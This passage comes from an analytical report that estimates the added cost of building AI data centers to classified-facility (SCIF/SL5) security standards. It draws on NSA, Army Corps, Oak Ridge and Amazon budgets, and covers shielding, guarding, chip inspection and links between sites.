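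An ordinary AI data center already has fences, cameras and controlled doors, so only part of the $37 would be an extra cost. That part would pay for better sensors, monitoring, and whatever the guards need to respond in time. The guards' wages are a running cost, so they don't count as capital spending.

Builders would price protected cabling by the length of conduit, plus the cost of its alarms. The published budgets don't list it separately. The National Security Agency allots $678,000 to information systems outside the Fort Meade building, which presumably includes the secure cabling the agency describes. That is less than 0.1 percent of the project's budget, but the campus may already have most of the conduit it needs. A new AI campus with many buildings would have to install all of its conduit.

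### Guarding the builders and getting approval

To stop anyone from planting a device in the walls, SCIF builders have to vet workers, escort those without clearance, control the site and inspect the work. Adamo Security's *Top factors and applications that increase the price of building a SCIF* says that citizenship rules shrink the pool of workers, which affects price and schedule.

The two best official figures for security administration differ by a factor of almost 30. The USACE model uses a factor of 0.80 for a building of more than 50,000 square feet with a low or medium threat and no shielding. Applied to an ordinary government office cost of $442 per square foot (an estimate explained below), that would be about $350 per square foot, or $270 million, for the Fort Meade building. The National Security Agency budgets only $10 million, or $13 per square foot, for clearances and the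 time lost to escorting workers.

Accounting differences probably explain only part of this gap. In its later bulletin, *Roles and Responsibilities for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) Planning and Design* (2015), USACE instructs planners to include security planning and construction security in the project's own budget. The Fort Meade budget also includes $53 million for general supervision and $4 million for other direct costs. Even if all of that went to security, the total would be $88 per square foot, about a quarter of the model's figure.

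The location may explain more, since the Fort Meade building is going up on a campus that already has guards and gates. The model's percentages may also be too high for very large projects, because a building 100 times as big doesn't need 100 times as many people to guard it. Both explanations suggest that a company building a large, fenced AI campus would pay something closer to the lower figure. But the company would first have to set up a guarded site, which the agency already had.

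Building the same 7,500-square-foot SCIF from the USACE bulletin in a friendly foreign country raises the premium from $3.2 million to $5.9 million. Most of the increase is for security labor.

Testing and accreditation add costs for each project or shielded enclosure. Before work begins, the Navy requires a construction security plan, a facility checklist, a TEMPEST checklist and drawings, all managed by a site security manager, according to slides from NAVFAC Washington (2022). At the end, an outside firm tests the shielding. DAVIS Construction says the accreditation package includes the test results, grounding plans and drawings of what the contractor built. The Fort Meade budget has no separate line for any of this. A company that certified itself under the SL5 draft would avoid the government's queue but would still need the tests to know whether the shield worked.

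### Why whole-building prices hide the premium

The 2012 bulletin told planners to put the extra cost of a SCIF on its own line in the budget form. The Fort Meade budget has no such line. Neither does the budget for a new command center at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in U.S. Special Operations Command's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025). Both buildings will be built to SCIF standards throughout, so their prices combine the costs of ordinary construction and security.

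Comparing them with other military buildings doesn't reveal the premium either. The table shows each price divided by the budget's local cost index, to put them all at average US prices.

| Building | Square feet | Budgeted price per square foot | At average US prices | Described as a SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade operations building | 760,000 | $751 | $766 | Yes |
| Fort Bragg command center | 99,900 | $804 | $903 | Yes |
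| Camp Lejeune team facilities | 127,200 | $882 | $900 | No |
| Camp Lejeune battalion operations | 73,400 | $1,064 | $1,086 | No |
| Raven Rock addition | 7,917 | $1,233 | $1,091 | No |
| Guam command center | 57,000 | $5,018 | $1,825 | No |
| Guam switchgear building | 5,500 | $7,705 | $2,802 | No |
| Guam entry control building | 1,000 | $806 | $293 | No |

The two SCIFs cost no more than most of the other buildings, but the buildings differ enough in size and purpose to hide a SCIF premium of several hundred dollars. Part of the Camp Lejeune operations building may well be a SCIF too, since it has space for intelligence work.

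The switchgear building, which holds electrical equipment, matters most for an AI cluster. It costs more than nine times as much per square foot as the entry control building on the same site. Expensive equipment can raise the cost per square foot without making the walls harder to build.

### Applying office prices to a data hall

Data centers are closer in cost per square foot to the switchgear building than to an office. Epoch's typical facility cost is $14 million per megawatt of server power. If we assume a megawatt needs 4,000 square feet of building, that is $3,500 per square foot, though designs vary a lot. In Bernstein's October breakdown, land and buildings account for only about a third of the facility cost.

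The SCIF premium should therefore be calculated from the price of an office building, which is what the USACE construction factors apply to, and not from the full price of a data center. For a large, shielded building in the US, the factors add up to 1.40. Applied to a data center's $3,500 per square foot, they would give a premium of $4,900 per square foot, which wrongly assumes that every generator and chiller needs a secure version.

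The Fort Meade budget gives a way to estimate a current office price. If the building has no RF shielding, the model's construction factors add up to 0.70, and its price should be 1.70 times that of an ordinary office. Dividing $751 by 1.70 gives $442. The estimates below use that price:

- The low estimate has no shielding or sound control, so the construction factor is 0.40. It assumes guarded construction costs as much as at Fort Meade.
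- The middle estimate adds shielding, which the SL5 draft requires, and raises the construction factor to 1.40.
- The high estimate also uses the Army model's security administration factor for the highest threat, 1.30, in place of the Fort Meade figure.

| Premium over an ordinary data center | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure construction, per square foot | $177 | $619 | $619 | Inferred from USACE factors and the $442 office price |
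| Guarded construction, per square foot | $13 | $13 | $574 | Low and middle: National Security Agency budget. High: inferred from USACE factors |
| Alarms, access control and site protection, per square foot | $37 | $37 | $37 | National Security Agency budget |
| Total per square foot | $227 | $669 | $1,230 | Inferred |
| Per megawatt of IT power | $0.9 million | $2.7 million | $4.9 million | Inferred, at 4,000 square feet per megawatt |
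| Per one-gigawatt project | $0.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.9 billion | Inferred |

None of these figures is a measured final cost. The budgeted figures come closest because they are for a real building whose construction was due to start in July 2024. But budgets can change, and this one includes an $80 million "cost variation" from October 2024. The totals also leave out contingency and supervision, which add about 12 percent to the Fort Meade contract.

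The middle estimate could easily be too high. If the Fort Meade building does have RF shielding, the implied office price falls to $313 per square foot and the middle estimate to $488. Private companies may also pay less than the government. According to slides from NAVFAC (2026), the Navy's construction command, military barracks cost on average 68.3 percent more than similar commercial buildings. Labor requirements account for 22 percentage points of that, subcontracting goals for 9.5, and physical components for only 8.5. A company would avoid many of those rules, but the limits on who can build a SCIF would still add some of the labor cost.

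Power filters could raise the estimate. At 4,000 square feet per megawatt, a data center supplies 250 watts of IT power per square foot, perhaps 25 times what an office uses. If filters make up 5 percent of the shielding cost in an office and their price rises in proportion to the power they carry, they would add about $370 per square foot, or $1.5 million per megawatt. That would raise the middle estimate by more than half. The 5 percent is only an illustration. Bringing power through the shield at a higher voltage would reduce the current and probably the cost, but a quote from a filter manufacturer would improve the estimate more than further refining the office figures.

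The floor area inside the shield matters even more. The estimates assume that the whole building is secure. Vera Rubin racks draw 220 kilowatts each, so a megawatt needs only four or five, which would fit in about 230 square feet at 50 square feet per rack, including the aisles. A design that kept the generators, chillers and transformers outside the shield could shrink the secure area by a factor of ten or more. The price would fall by less, because the same power, coolant and data would still have to cross the smaller boundary. Adamo Security similarly says of offices that halving the size of a 600-square-foot SCIF does not halve its price.

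## What have governments paid for classified computing facilities?

In 2011 the US government budgeted $14 million per megawatt for one large classified data center and $24 million for another, not counting the computers. At most about a sixth of the construction cost was for items that could be security. Adjusted for inflation and for the smaller floor area of a modern AI data center, these budgets suggest a security premium of around $1.4 million per megawatt. That is about half the middle item-by-item estimate of $2.7 million, and it makes the high estimate of $4.9 million look unlikely. Public totals for more recent projects either cover only part of the work or include too much else for a security premium to be visible.

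### Oak Ridge's $200 million contract

The closest public match to a secure AI cluster is a classified supercomputing building that a US government laboratory is planning in Tennessee. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility*, the building will have about 329,000 square feet of floor space and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. Two computer halls will sit above the electrical and cooling equipment, next to a three-story block for staff. Design and construction will follow ICD 705.

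In a procurement notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimates the value of the work at $200 million. That comes to $608 per square foot, or $2.0 million to $2.9 million per megawatt. The laboratory plans to request bids in October 2026 and award the contract in March 2027.

This figure almost certainly covers only part of the project. The buildings, power and cooling of an ordinary commercial data center cost about $14 million per megawatt, so a facility of this size would cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion before any special security. Bernstein's allowance for land and buildings alone would exceed $300 million.

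Oak Ridge National Laboratory's job advertisement *Senior Project Controls Staff Member* (2026) is for someone to manage costs in "phase 1" of the project and help develop its cost baseline. So the project probably has later phases, and it had no settled budget in January. The procurement notice covers a single solicitation under the industry code for commercial and institutional building construction, which would fit either a bare building or a fully equipped one. Most likely the $200 million pays for building work or a first phase, and the laboratory will buy much of the power and cooling equipment separately. The project's total cost does not appear to be public.

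The Oak Ridge design has 3,300 to 4,700 square feet per megawatt, which supports the 4,000 assumed in the item-by-item estimate. The contract price is a weaker check, because the laboratory could easily be leaving the shielding to a later contract. The middle estimate allows $669 per square foot for security alone, more than the contract allows for everything, so the estimate is too high if the contract includes all the secure construction.

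### The Utah and Fort Meade budgets

The National Security Agency (NSA) has built two data centers with much better publicly available figures: the Utah Data Center, on a National Guard post south of Salt Lake City, and the High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade. The Fort Meade center is separate from the newer operations building there, whose budget the item-by-item estimate uses.

The Department of Defense's *FY 2012 Military Construction Project Data* (2011) itemizes the budgets for the Utah and Fort Meade data centers, both of which are SCIFs. The "technical load" (power for the computers themselves) is 65 megawatts in Utah and 60 megawatts at Fort Meade.

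| Budget in $ millions | Utah | Fort Meade |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems | 648.8 | 225.0 |
| Mechanical systems, mostly cooling | 215.2 | 118.4 |
| Building shells | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| "Building enhancements" | 111.3 | 65.2 |
| Building security | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Perimeter security | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| Construction security | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Visitor and vehicle control centers | 18.2 | 12.2 |
| Other construction | 227.9 | 231.0 |
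| **Construction cost** | **1,330.1** | **748.4** |
| Contingency, supervision and design | 199.4 | 112.2 |
| **Total** | **1,529.5** | **860.6** |

The totals come to $23.5 million per megawatt in Utah and $14.3 million at Fort Meade. Most of that difference comes from electrical systems, not secrecy. These systems cost $10.0 million per megawatt in Utah and $3.8 million at Fort Meade, which explains almost four-fifths of the gap in construction cost. Jacobs' *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy* mentions generators and uninterruptible power supplies for 100 percent of the Utah center's load. Kiewit, the contractor that built the Fort Meade center, lists only 21 megawatts of backup there. Someone comparing one of these buildings with a commercial site could easily mistake the cost of backup power for the cost of security.

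#### How much of the money went to security

Three budget lines are plainly for security: protecting the building from attack, controlling the perimeter, and guarding the construction work. Together they cost $52 million in Utah and $46 million at Fort Meade, or about $0.8 million per megawatt at each site. Only part of that is extra cost.

The secure rooms are probably in the "building enhancements" line. The Department of Defense includes SCIF construction among the enhancements "for IT and security", so part of the line is for IT. If the whole line is counted as security, along with the visitor and vehicle checkpoints, the totals rise to $182 million in Utah (14 percent of the construction cost) and $123 million at Fort Meade (16 percent).

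The two enhancement budgets are almost identical per square foot, at $111 in Utah and $109 at Fort Meade, which suggests that planners priced the enhancements by floor area. These figures use the one million square feet that NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives for Utah and the 600,000 that Dice's *NSA Building Massive Datacenter in Maryland* (2013) gives for Fort Meade.

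It is harder to tell how much shielding this bought. Kiewit lists emanation protection at Fort Meade, and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. At the Army's 2012 prices, building all 600,000 square feet as a shielded SCIF would have cost about $212 million, more than three times the $65 million in the enhancements line. But only about 70,000 square feet hold critical equipment, according to Timmons Group, the center's civil engineer. Shielding just that space, and building the rest as a SCIF without shielding or sound control, would have cost about $78 million. That is much closer to the $65 million, though lighter shielding around a larger area might also fit the budget.

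Distance may also have reduced the need for shielding. Kiewit left 300 feet between the building and its perimeter fence.

#### What the budgets leave out

These budgets leave out some security spending. The Fort Meade total excludes $112 million from other appropriations for equipment, furniture and "IT & Security Fit-up". The National Security Agency also lists $193.5 million of furniture, security, IT and audiovisual equipment separately from the budget for the newer operations building. The agency doesn't publish a breakdown of either sum, and most of its other spending is secret.

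Network equipment is another example. The Fort Meade construction budget includes $7 million for communications, but Dice reports a separate $127 million contract with BAE Systems for the center's network infrastructure and some software.

Public totals for Utah vary for similar reasons. At the groundbreaking in January 2011, the NSA put the cost at $1.2 billion, which may have been the value of the main construction contract. Associated Press' *NSA data center runs into electrical problems* (2013) gives $1.7 billion. That is close to the $1.53 billion budget plus $192 million for equipment and utilities, which the Department of Defense lists separately. The NSA also hired a Utah state authority to provide the site's utilities under a separate contract, so the building contract alone would understate the project's cost, as the Oak Ridge notice probably does for that site.

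The floor area is uncertain too. Jacobs gives 1.45 million square feet for Utah, nearly 50% more than the NSA's figure. Utah cost anywhere from about $830 to $1,700 per square foot, depending on the cost and area used. Costs per megawatt are more reliable, provided the power and the price come from the same plan. Data Center Knowledge reported an earlier plan for 30 megawatts with a possible 35 more, whereas the price in the 2011 budget is for all 65.

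### A power upgrade at a weapons laboratory

The computing center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, opened in 2004 and has housed some of the world's largest classified computers (Simpson, *LLNL Breaks Ground on Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project*). To prepare the center for the El Capitan supercomputer, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, expanded its electrical system from 45 to 85 megawatts and more than doubled its cooling (NNSA, 2022).

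The upgrade at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory came in under its $100 million budget, according to the laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. That is less than $2.5 million per added megawatt. The figure is low because the laboratory already had a secure building, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a new secure data center.

The Livermore upgrade offers some evidence on whether a secure building can outlast several generations of computers. The building was about 18 years old when it got new power and cooling, and the work cost far less than the $600 million contract for El Capitan itself (Department of Energy, *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*, 2019). This is only one case, and the rules for weapons secrets differ from those for a SCIF, but it suggests that adding power and cooling to a classified building need not be prohibitively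 expensive.

### Amazon's $50 billion for government AI

The largest public figure comes from Amazon, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction starting in 2026. The $50 billion includes computing hardware, both Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips.

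Dividing the two numbers gives about $38.5 billion per gigawatt. Recent estimates for commercial clusters run from $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $40 billion to $54 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Amazon doesn't specify which kind of power it means, but its government clusters don't look more expensive than commercial ones either way.

We can't infer much about the cost of a SCIF from Amazon's $50 billion investment, because Amazon is spreading the 1.3 gigawatts of capacity over three groups of data centers (Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud) without giving the size of each. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, and Secret information doesn't need a SCIF unless it is also compartmented intelligence. Perhaps only a small part of the capacity will be in SCIFs.

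If secure construction added the high estimate of $4.9 billion per gigawatt to a third of Amazon's capacity, the average cost would rise by about $1.6 billion per gigawatt, or 4 percent. The choice of chip could easily offset that increase, because in Bernstein's October estimates a gigawatt of OpenAI's own chips costs $4.9 billion less than a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin. Amazon's total would therefore be consistent with any premium in the item-by-item range, including none.

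Amazon's announcement that it will spend up to $50 billion is some evidence against an enormous premium for secure construction. If secure construction doubled the cost of a cluster, and a third of the capacity needed it, the average should be above $50 billion per gigawatt, which is more than the announcement implies. But Amazon could still revise both the spending and the capacity.

Amazon has also run a Top Secret cloud since 2014, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025) describes the plan as including data center expansion as well as new construction. An AI company building its first secure site would not have this head start.

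### Checking the item-by-item estimate

The table lists these projects and the National Security Agency's planned $500 million purchase of a campus in San Antonio, Texas. The agency currently leases the campus, which includes offices, a warehouse and a data center.

| Project and date of price | Floor area, sq ft | Power, MW | Cost | Per sq ft | Per MW | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
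| Oak Ridge, 2026 | 329,000 | 70–100 | $200 million | $608 | $2.0–2.9 million | One contract, probably for part of the project |
| Utah, 2011 | 1,000,000 | 65 | $1,530 million | $1,530 | $23.5 million | Buildings, power, cooling and site work |
| Fort Meade computing center, 2011 | 600,000 | 60 | $861 million | $1,434 | $14.3 million | Buildings, power, cooling and site work |
| Livermore, 2022 | No new building | 40 added | Under $100 million | – | Under $2.5 million | Power and cooling upgrade |
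| San Antonio, 2025 | 953,000 | Not public | $500 million | $525 | – | Land and existing buildings |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not public | About 1,300 | Up to $50 billion | – | $38.5 million | Data centers and computing hardware |

Only Utah and the Fort Meade computing center are documented in enough detail to test the estimate, and their prices are 15 years old. The office prices used in the item-by-item estimate have risen by a factor of 1.75, from $252 per square foot in 2012 to $442 now. If the two facilities' costs rose by the same factor, the Fort Meade computing center would cost roughly $25 million per megawatt today and Utah roughly $41 million.

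Both are far above the commercial figure of $14 million, but security accounts for at most part of the difference. In the same updated prices, all the items that might be for security come to $3.6 million per megawatt at Fort Meade and $4.9 million in Utah, before contingency and supervision. Backup power explains some of the rest, and government building rules probably do too. Removing a markup as large as the Navy's 68 percent on barracks would bring Fort Meade's cost down to $15 million per megawatt.

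Those security costs still look close to the high estimate, mainly because the NSA's buildings are large for the power they use. Fort Meade has 10,000 square feet per megawatt and Utah more than 15,000, compared with the 4,000 assumed for an AI data center. Even the computer halls were planned for only 650 to 860 watts per square foot, whereas Vera Rubin racks would draw about 4,400, at 50 square feet per rack.

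If security costs scale with floor area, as the enhancements seem to, the price per square foot is a better guide. In updated prices, it is $318 in Utah and $360 at Fort Meade. At 4,000 square feet per megawatt, that gives $1.3 million to $1.4 million per megawatt. Adding all $112 million of Fort Meade's separate equipment and fit-up would raise its figure to $2.7 million per megawatt, the same as the middle estimate, though some of that money certainly went on furniture and IT.

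This estimate may be too high or too low. If the newer operations building turns out to have RF shielding, the multiplier would fall from 1.75 to 1.24 and the premium would be $0.9 million to $1.0 million per megawatt. The estimate may be too low because the number of filters and shielded cooling pipes depends more on power than on floor area. An AI data center would need as many of them per megawatt as the NSA did, or more if the NSA shielded only part of its equipment.

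The clearest result is that the Army's factors for construction security are far too high for buildings of this size, unless the NSA paid for most of this work from other funds. The high estimate, which uses those factors, includes $574 per square foot for guarding the builders. The NSA budgeted $10 per square foot for construction security in Utah and $15 at the Fort Meade computing center, in 2011 prices, close to the $13 at the newer operations building. Existing guards are unlikely to explain the low figure in Utah, because it was a new NSA site.

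## Which security costs grow with the cluster, and which do not?

Most of the security premium grows with the cluster. In the middle item-by-item estimate of $2.7 billion for a gigawatt, about 93 percent pays for the shielded enclosure, whose cost rises with floor area. Only the other 7 percent, for site protection and construction security, gets much cheaper per megawatt as a site grows. A company can therefore save far more by shielding less floor area than by building one very large campus.

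The table sorts the costs by what drives them. The last two columns show how each cost changes if a company builds ten times the capacity on one site, or splits the same capacity equally over five sites.

| Cost driver | Examples | Ten times the capacity, one site | Same capacity, five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project or site | Design, accreditation, control room, core guard force | Little change | Up to 5 times |
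| Site perimeter | Fence, sensors | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Enclosed surface | Shielding, reinforced walls | Nearly 10 times | About the same |
| Power and heat | Power filters, coolant openings | 10 times | About the same |
| Racks and chips | Inspection, shielded racks | 10 times | About the same |
| Links between sites | Encryption devices | None | 4 to 10 links |

### Fences, guards and approvals

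A gigawatt site needs one construction security plan, one control room and one accreditation, the same as a 50-megawatt site. Its paperwork will be longer, but not 20 times longer.

The core guard force also need not grow much with the cluster. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time people, regardless of how many chips it protects. A large campus doesn't need many more posts to meet response times. Guards at the center of a square 1,000-acre site, driving at 20 miles an hour, could reach any corner in under three minutes. That is within the five-minute limit for open storage, though they also need time to get into the building.

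The length of a perimeter fence grows with the square root of the area it encloses. A square site with area A needs a fence of length 4√A, so 100 acres needs 1.6 miles of fence and 1,000 acres needs 5 miles. Ten times the land therefore needs about 3.2 times as much fence and as many sensors along it.

The two NSA data centers in the 2011 budget offer a rough test of this sorting. Utah has 1.67 times the floor area of the Fort Meade computing center. Its "building enhancements", which probably include the secure rooms, cost 1.71 times as much. Perimeter security cost 1.24 times as much, construction security 1.11 times, and building security almost exactly the same. This is the expected order, but two sites are weak evidence. They also have nearly the same power, so a cost that scales with power would look fixed in this comparison.

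These economies of scale don't save much money overall. The middle estimate scales the NSA's $10 million for guarded construction and $28 million for site protection by floor area, to a combined $200 million for a gigawatt cluster. If the first cost stayed fixed and the second grew with the site's perimeter, the total would be about $74 million, a saving of less than 5 percent of the $2.7 billion.

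### Shielding follows the floor

A square, single-story room with sides of length s and walls of height h has this much surface to shield:

shield area = 2s² + 4sh

The first term is the roof and floor, and the second is the walls, which add little to the total in a wide, low hall. With 20-foot walls, a 10,000-square-foot room needs 2.8 square feet of shielding per square foot of floor. The ratio falls to 2.25 at 100,000 square feet and 2.08 at a million, so enlarging an already large hall barely reduces the shielding needed per square foot of floor.

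Dividing a campus into separate buildings also adds little cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each building at OpenAI's Abilene site uses about 147 megawatts, including cooling. By Epoch's usual ratios, a gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total, or eight to ten such buildings. Ten buildings totaling 4 million square feet need only about 4 percent more shielding than one building of the same area. They also need more entrances, and each shield needs its own test.

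Adding a second story saves more, because two floors share one roof. A two-story building with 100,000 square feet of floor and 40-foot walls needs about 1.4 square feet of shield per square foot of floor, compared with 2.25 for a single story. But if the second story holds only pumps and switchgear, leaving that story outside the shield would be cheaper.

#### How much floor a megawatt needs

Oak Ridge National Laboratory is the best public source for floor area because it gives both the size and the power of a planned classified facility. The building's 329,000 square feet work out to about 3,300 square feet per megawatt at 100 megawatts, or 4,700 at 70 megawatts. This area covers the whole building, including the plant level, offices and support space.

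The halls alone must be much smaller. If the support block took a fifth of the floor area and the rest were split evenly between plant and halls, the halls would have 1,300 to 1,900 square feet per megawatt. The NSA planned its halls in Utah and at Fort Meade for 650 to 860 watts per square foot, which is a similar 1,200 to 1,500 square feet per megawatt.

Vera Rubin racks could fit into far less space, about 230 square feet per megawatt including aisles. That figure leaves out storage, some network equipment and room for expansion, so a real hall would probably be larger.

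These figures depend on which power is counted. If Oak Ridge's 70 to 100 megawatts includes cooling, and the computers get five-sixths of it, the building has 3,900 to 5,600 square feet per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI also distinguishes IT power from server power, counting 1.14 watts of IT power for every watt that AI servers draw. That ratio explains almost all of the difference between its earlier capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and its current figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

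### Denser racks shrink the hall but not the plant

AI racks draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. The table shows how much hall floor space each megawatt of racks needs across that range, at 50 square feet per rack. The last column gives the cost of shielded construction for that space, using the middle estimate of $619 per square foot.

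| Power per rack | Racks per MW | Hall floor per MW | Secure construction per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kW | 33 | 1,670 sq ft | $1.03 million |
| 132 kW (Blackwell) | 7.6 | 380 sq ft | $0.23 million |
| 220 kW (Vera Rubin) | 4.5 | 230 sq ft | $0.14 million |
| 250 kW | 4 | 200 sq ft | $0.12 million |

Moving from Blackwell to Vera Rubin cuts the hall's floor area by 40 percent. This saves only about 150 of the building's 4,000 square feet per megawatt, or 4 percent, because the transformers and pumps still have to handle the same power. Rack density therefore affects shielding costs much more if the shield surrounds only the hall than if it surrounds the whole building.

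A company that wants a fixed amount of computing gains more from switching to Rubin. According to VentureBeat, a Blackwell rack performs 1.44 billion billion low-precision operations per second, and a Rubin rack performs 3.6 billion billion. The Rubin rack does 2.5 times the computing for 1.67 times the power, so the same work would need 60 percent less floor space in the data hall and a third less power.

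### Power and cooling openings

The number of power filters and coolant openings grows with the cluster's power, so packing the same power into fewer racks doesn't reduce it. Power Systems Design describes one manufacturer's filters, rated from 16 amps for a single power inlet to 4,800 amps for a building's main supply. At 480 volts, a three-phase feed of 4,800 amps carries about 4 megawatts, so a gigawatt cluster would need about 250 such feeds, with filters on every line.

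Bringing in power at 13,800 volts would cut the current by a factor of 29, but the transformers would then have to sit inside the shield, where they would take up expensive floor space and add heat. The filters would also have to withstand the higher voltage. Filters waste some power and take up space too.

All the cooling water has to cross the shield, so the openings for it also grow with the cluster. Carrying away a megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 liters per second. For a gigawatt, with water moving at two meters per second, the supply pipes need a combined opening of about 12 square meters, and the return pipes need the same. The water often passes through the shield in bundles of narrow tubes.

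The Army's price model bases the cost of shielding on office floor area, so it can't be used to estimate how these costs grow. In a dense AI hall, the openings in the shielding could easily cost more than the walls.

### Costs that return with every new generation of chips

Inspecting a chip or shielding a rack costs the same however closely the racks are spaced. The number of racks depends heavily on the design. By Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt cluster has 3,557 Rubin racks or 9,783 Google systems. At an illustrative $100,000 per enclosure, shielding would cost $356 million for the Rubin cluster and $978 million for the Google cluster.

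These costs can also recur. A company that replaced its chips every five years would pay for five rounds of inspection over a building's 25-year life. It might keep the shielded racks, but only if the next generation of hardware fits inside them and their filters and coolant openings can handle the extra power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is designing its building for "technical refresh", so it plans to replace computers inside a finished secure facility.

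Replacement chips cost more to install than the first set because they have to go into a working Red Zone, whereas the first set could arrive before the Red Zone's access rules take effect. Under the SL5 draft, only people with its highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Everyone else, including technicians from the chip vendor, needs a continuous escort.

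#### Inspecting a sample or inspecting everything

Inspection can be nearly a fixed cost, depending on what the company is looking for. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to check that their security features work. They also want companies to physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

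Suppose a fraction p of the chips has a flaw, and the test always detects it. The chance of finding at least one flawed chip in a random sample of n is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are flawed, a sample of 298 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one flawed chip. This calculation doesn't depend on the cluster's size, so 298 chips would be enough for a 100-megawatt cluster or a gigawatt one.

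An attacker could succeed by altering far fewer than 1 percent of the chips, however. A gigawatt of Rubin racks has about 256,000 chips. If an attacker had tampered with only ten, the same sample would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A company worried about that attack would have to inspect nearly every chip, so its inspection costs would grow with the cluster.

### Shielding a building, a hall or a rack

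The SL5 draft leaves open whether to separate the most sensitive systems by rack, room or building. That choice affects how much shielding a company buys and how many openings it has to protect.

The best public comparison comes from research on arms control for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how treaty inspectors could stop a data center's owner from sending hidden signals. One example is a metal enclosure around a pod of eight Blackwell racks, with panels covering 68 square meters (about 730 square feet).

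The table compares that pod with other boundaries for a cluster of Blackwell racks. It assumes ten buildings of 400,000 square feet each, or ten halls with 50 square feet per rack. The single rack is two feet wide, four feet deep and seven and a half feet high.

| Boundary | Enclosures per GW of IT power | Shield per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building | 10 | 8,500 sq ft |
| Computer hall | 10 | 900 sq ft |
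| Eight-rack pod | 950 | 700 sq ft |
| Single rack | 7,600 | 800 sq ft |

Almost all the saving in metal comes from leaving the plant outside the shield. Shielding pods or racks instead of a whole hall saves little more, and it multiplies the number of doors, filters and coolant connections. Staff would have to test each enclosure and reseal it after repairs. But small enclosures are easier to make in a factory, and opening one for maintenance doesn't break the shield around the rest.

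MIRI estimates that the parts for one pod cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the pod's racks. The bare sheet steel would cost only about $310 to $445. Power filters are probably the largest expense, which supports the suspicion that office prices understate their cost. At 132 kilowatts per rack, the parts would cost $33 million to $142 million per gigawatt.

That is far below the $2.7 billion estimate for a secure building, but it covers much less. It assumes mass production for worldwide use and excludes guards and inspections. The design also lets through a few thousand bits per second. This is acceptable for the treaty because a large model would take years to leak at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second.

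The SL5 draft is far stricter. Its shielded racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels from one kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power, or a millionth of what a 40-decibel room lets through. Tests indicate that some existing enclosures reach 100 decibels from at least 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz, according to MIRI, but the airflow, power cables and optical links of an AI rack would make that harder. A company that followed the draft would pay for the shield around the room as well as the shielded racks.

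#### Relying on distance

A company could instead keep eavesdroppers far enough away that the signals fade. Under NATO's system of protection zones, equipment with a wide secure perimeter may not need extra emanation protection, according to ETM4U's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. ETM4U sells shielded equipment, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often customers can do without shielding.

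Keeping a building away from its fence costs less per megawatt as a site grows, but shielding does not. A square, single-story building with 4,000 square feet per megawatt and a 300-foot gap to the fence, as at Fort Meade, would need about 15 acres for 10 megawatts, or 1.5 acres per megawatt. For a gigawatt, it would need about 155 acres, or 0.16 acres per megawatt. Splitting the gigawatt among ten separate buildings would require more land, but large AI campuses often have plenty.

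Distance wouldn't remove the need for power filters or protect against a listening device inside the fence. A company following the current SL5 draft would have to shield the Red Zone anyway.

### Splitting one cluster over several sites

Companies may want several sites because no single place has enough power. Each site needs its own accreditation, control room and guard force, though the company can reuse much of the design. Five equal sites need about 2.2 times as much fence as one site with the same total area, but the cost of shielding changes little.

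The sites also need secure links. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series where a link meets a facility, from different manufacturers, so that one manufacturer's mistake doesn't expose the traffic. The other end needs a matching pair, so each link needs at least four devices. Five sites need four links and 16 devices if four of them connect to a central fifth, or ten links and 40 devices if every site connects directly to every other. Busy links may need more devices.

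The restrictions on moving data may be a bigger problem with this arrangement than the money. Under the draft, each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly over a network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be practical. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives.

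Training a model across several sites usually requires repeated exchanges of large updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make this infeasible, though they speculate that some training could work with one exchange of drives a day. They also don't know whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a hostile state, even with several encryption devices. If the links can't, a company may have to put its whole training cluster on one site, however much the power there costs.

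### How much of a cluster can stay outside

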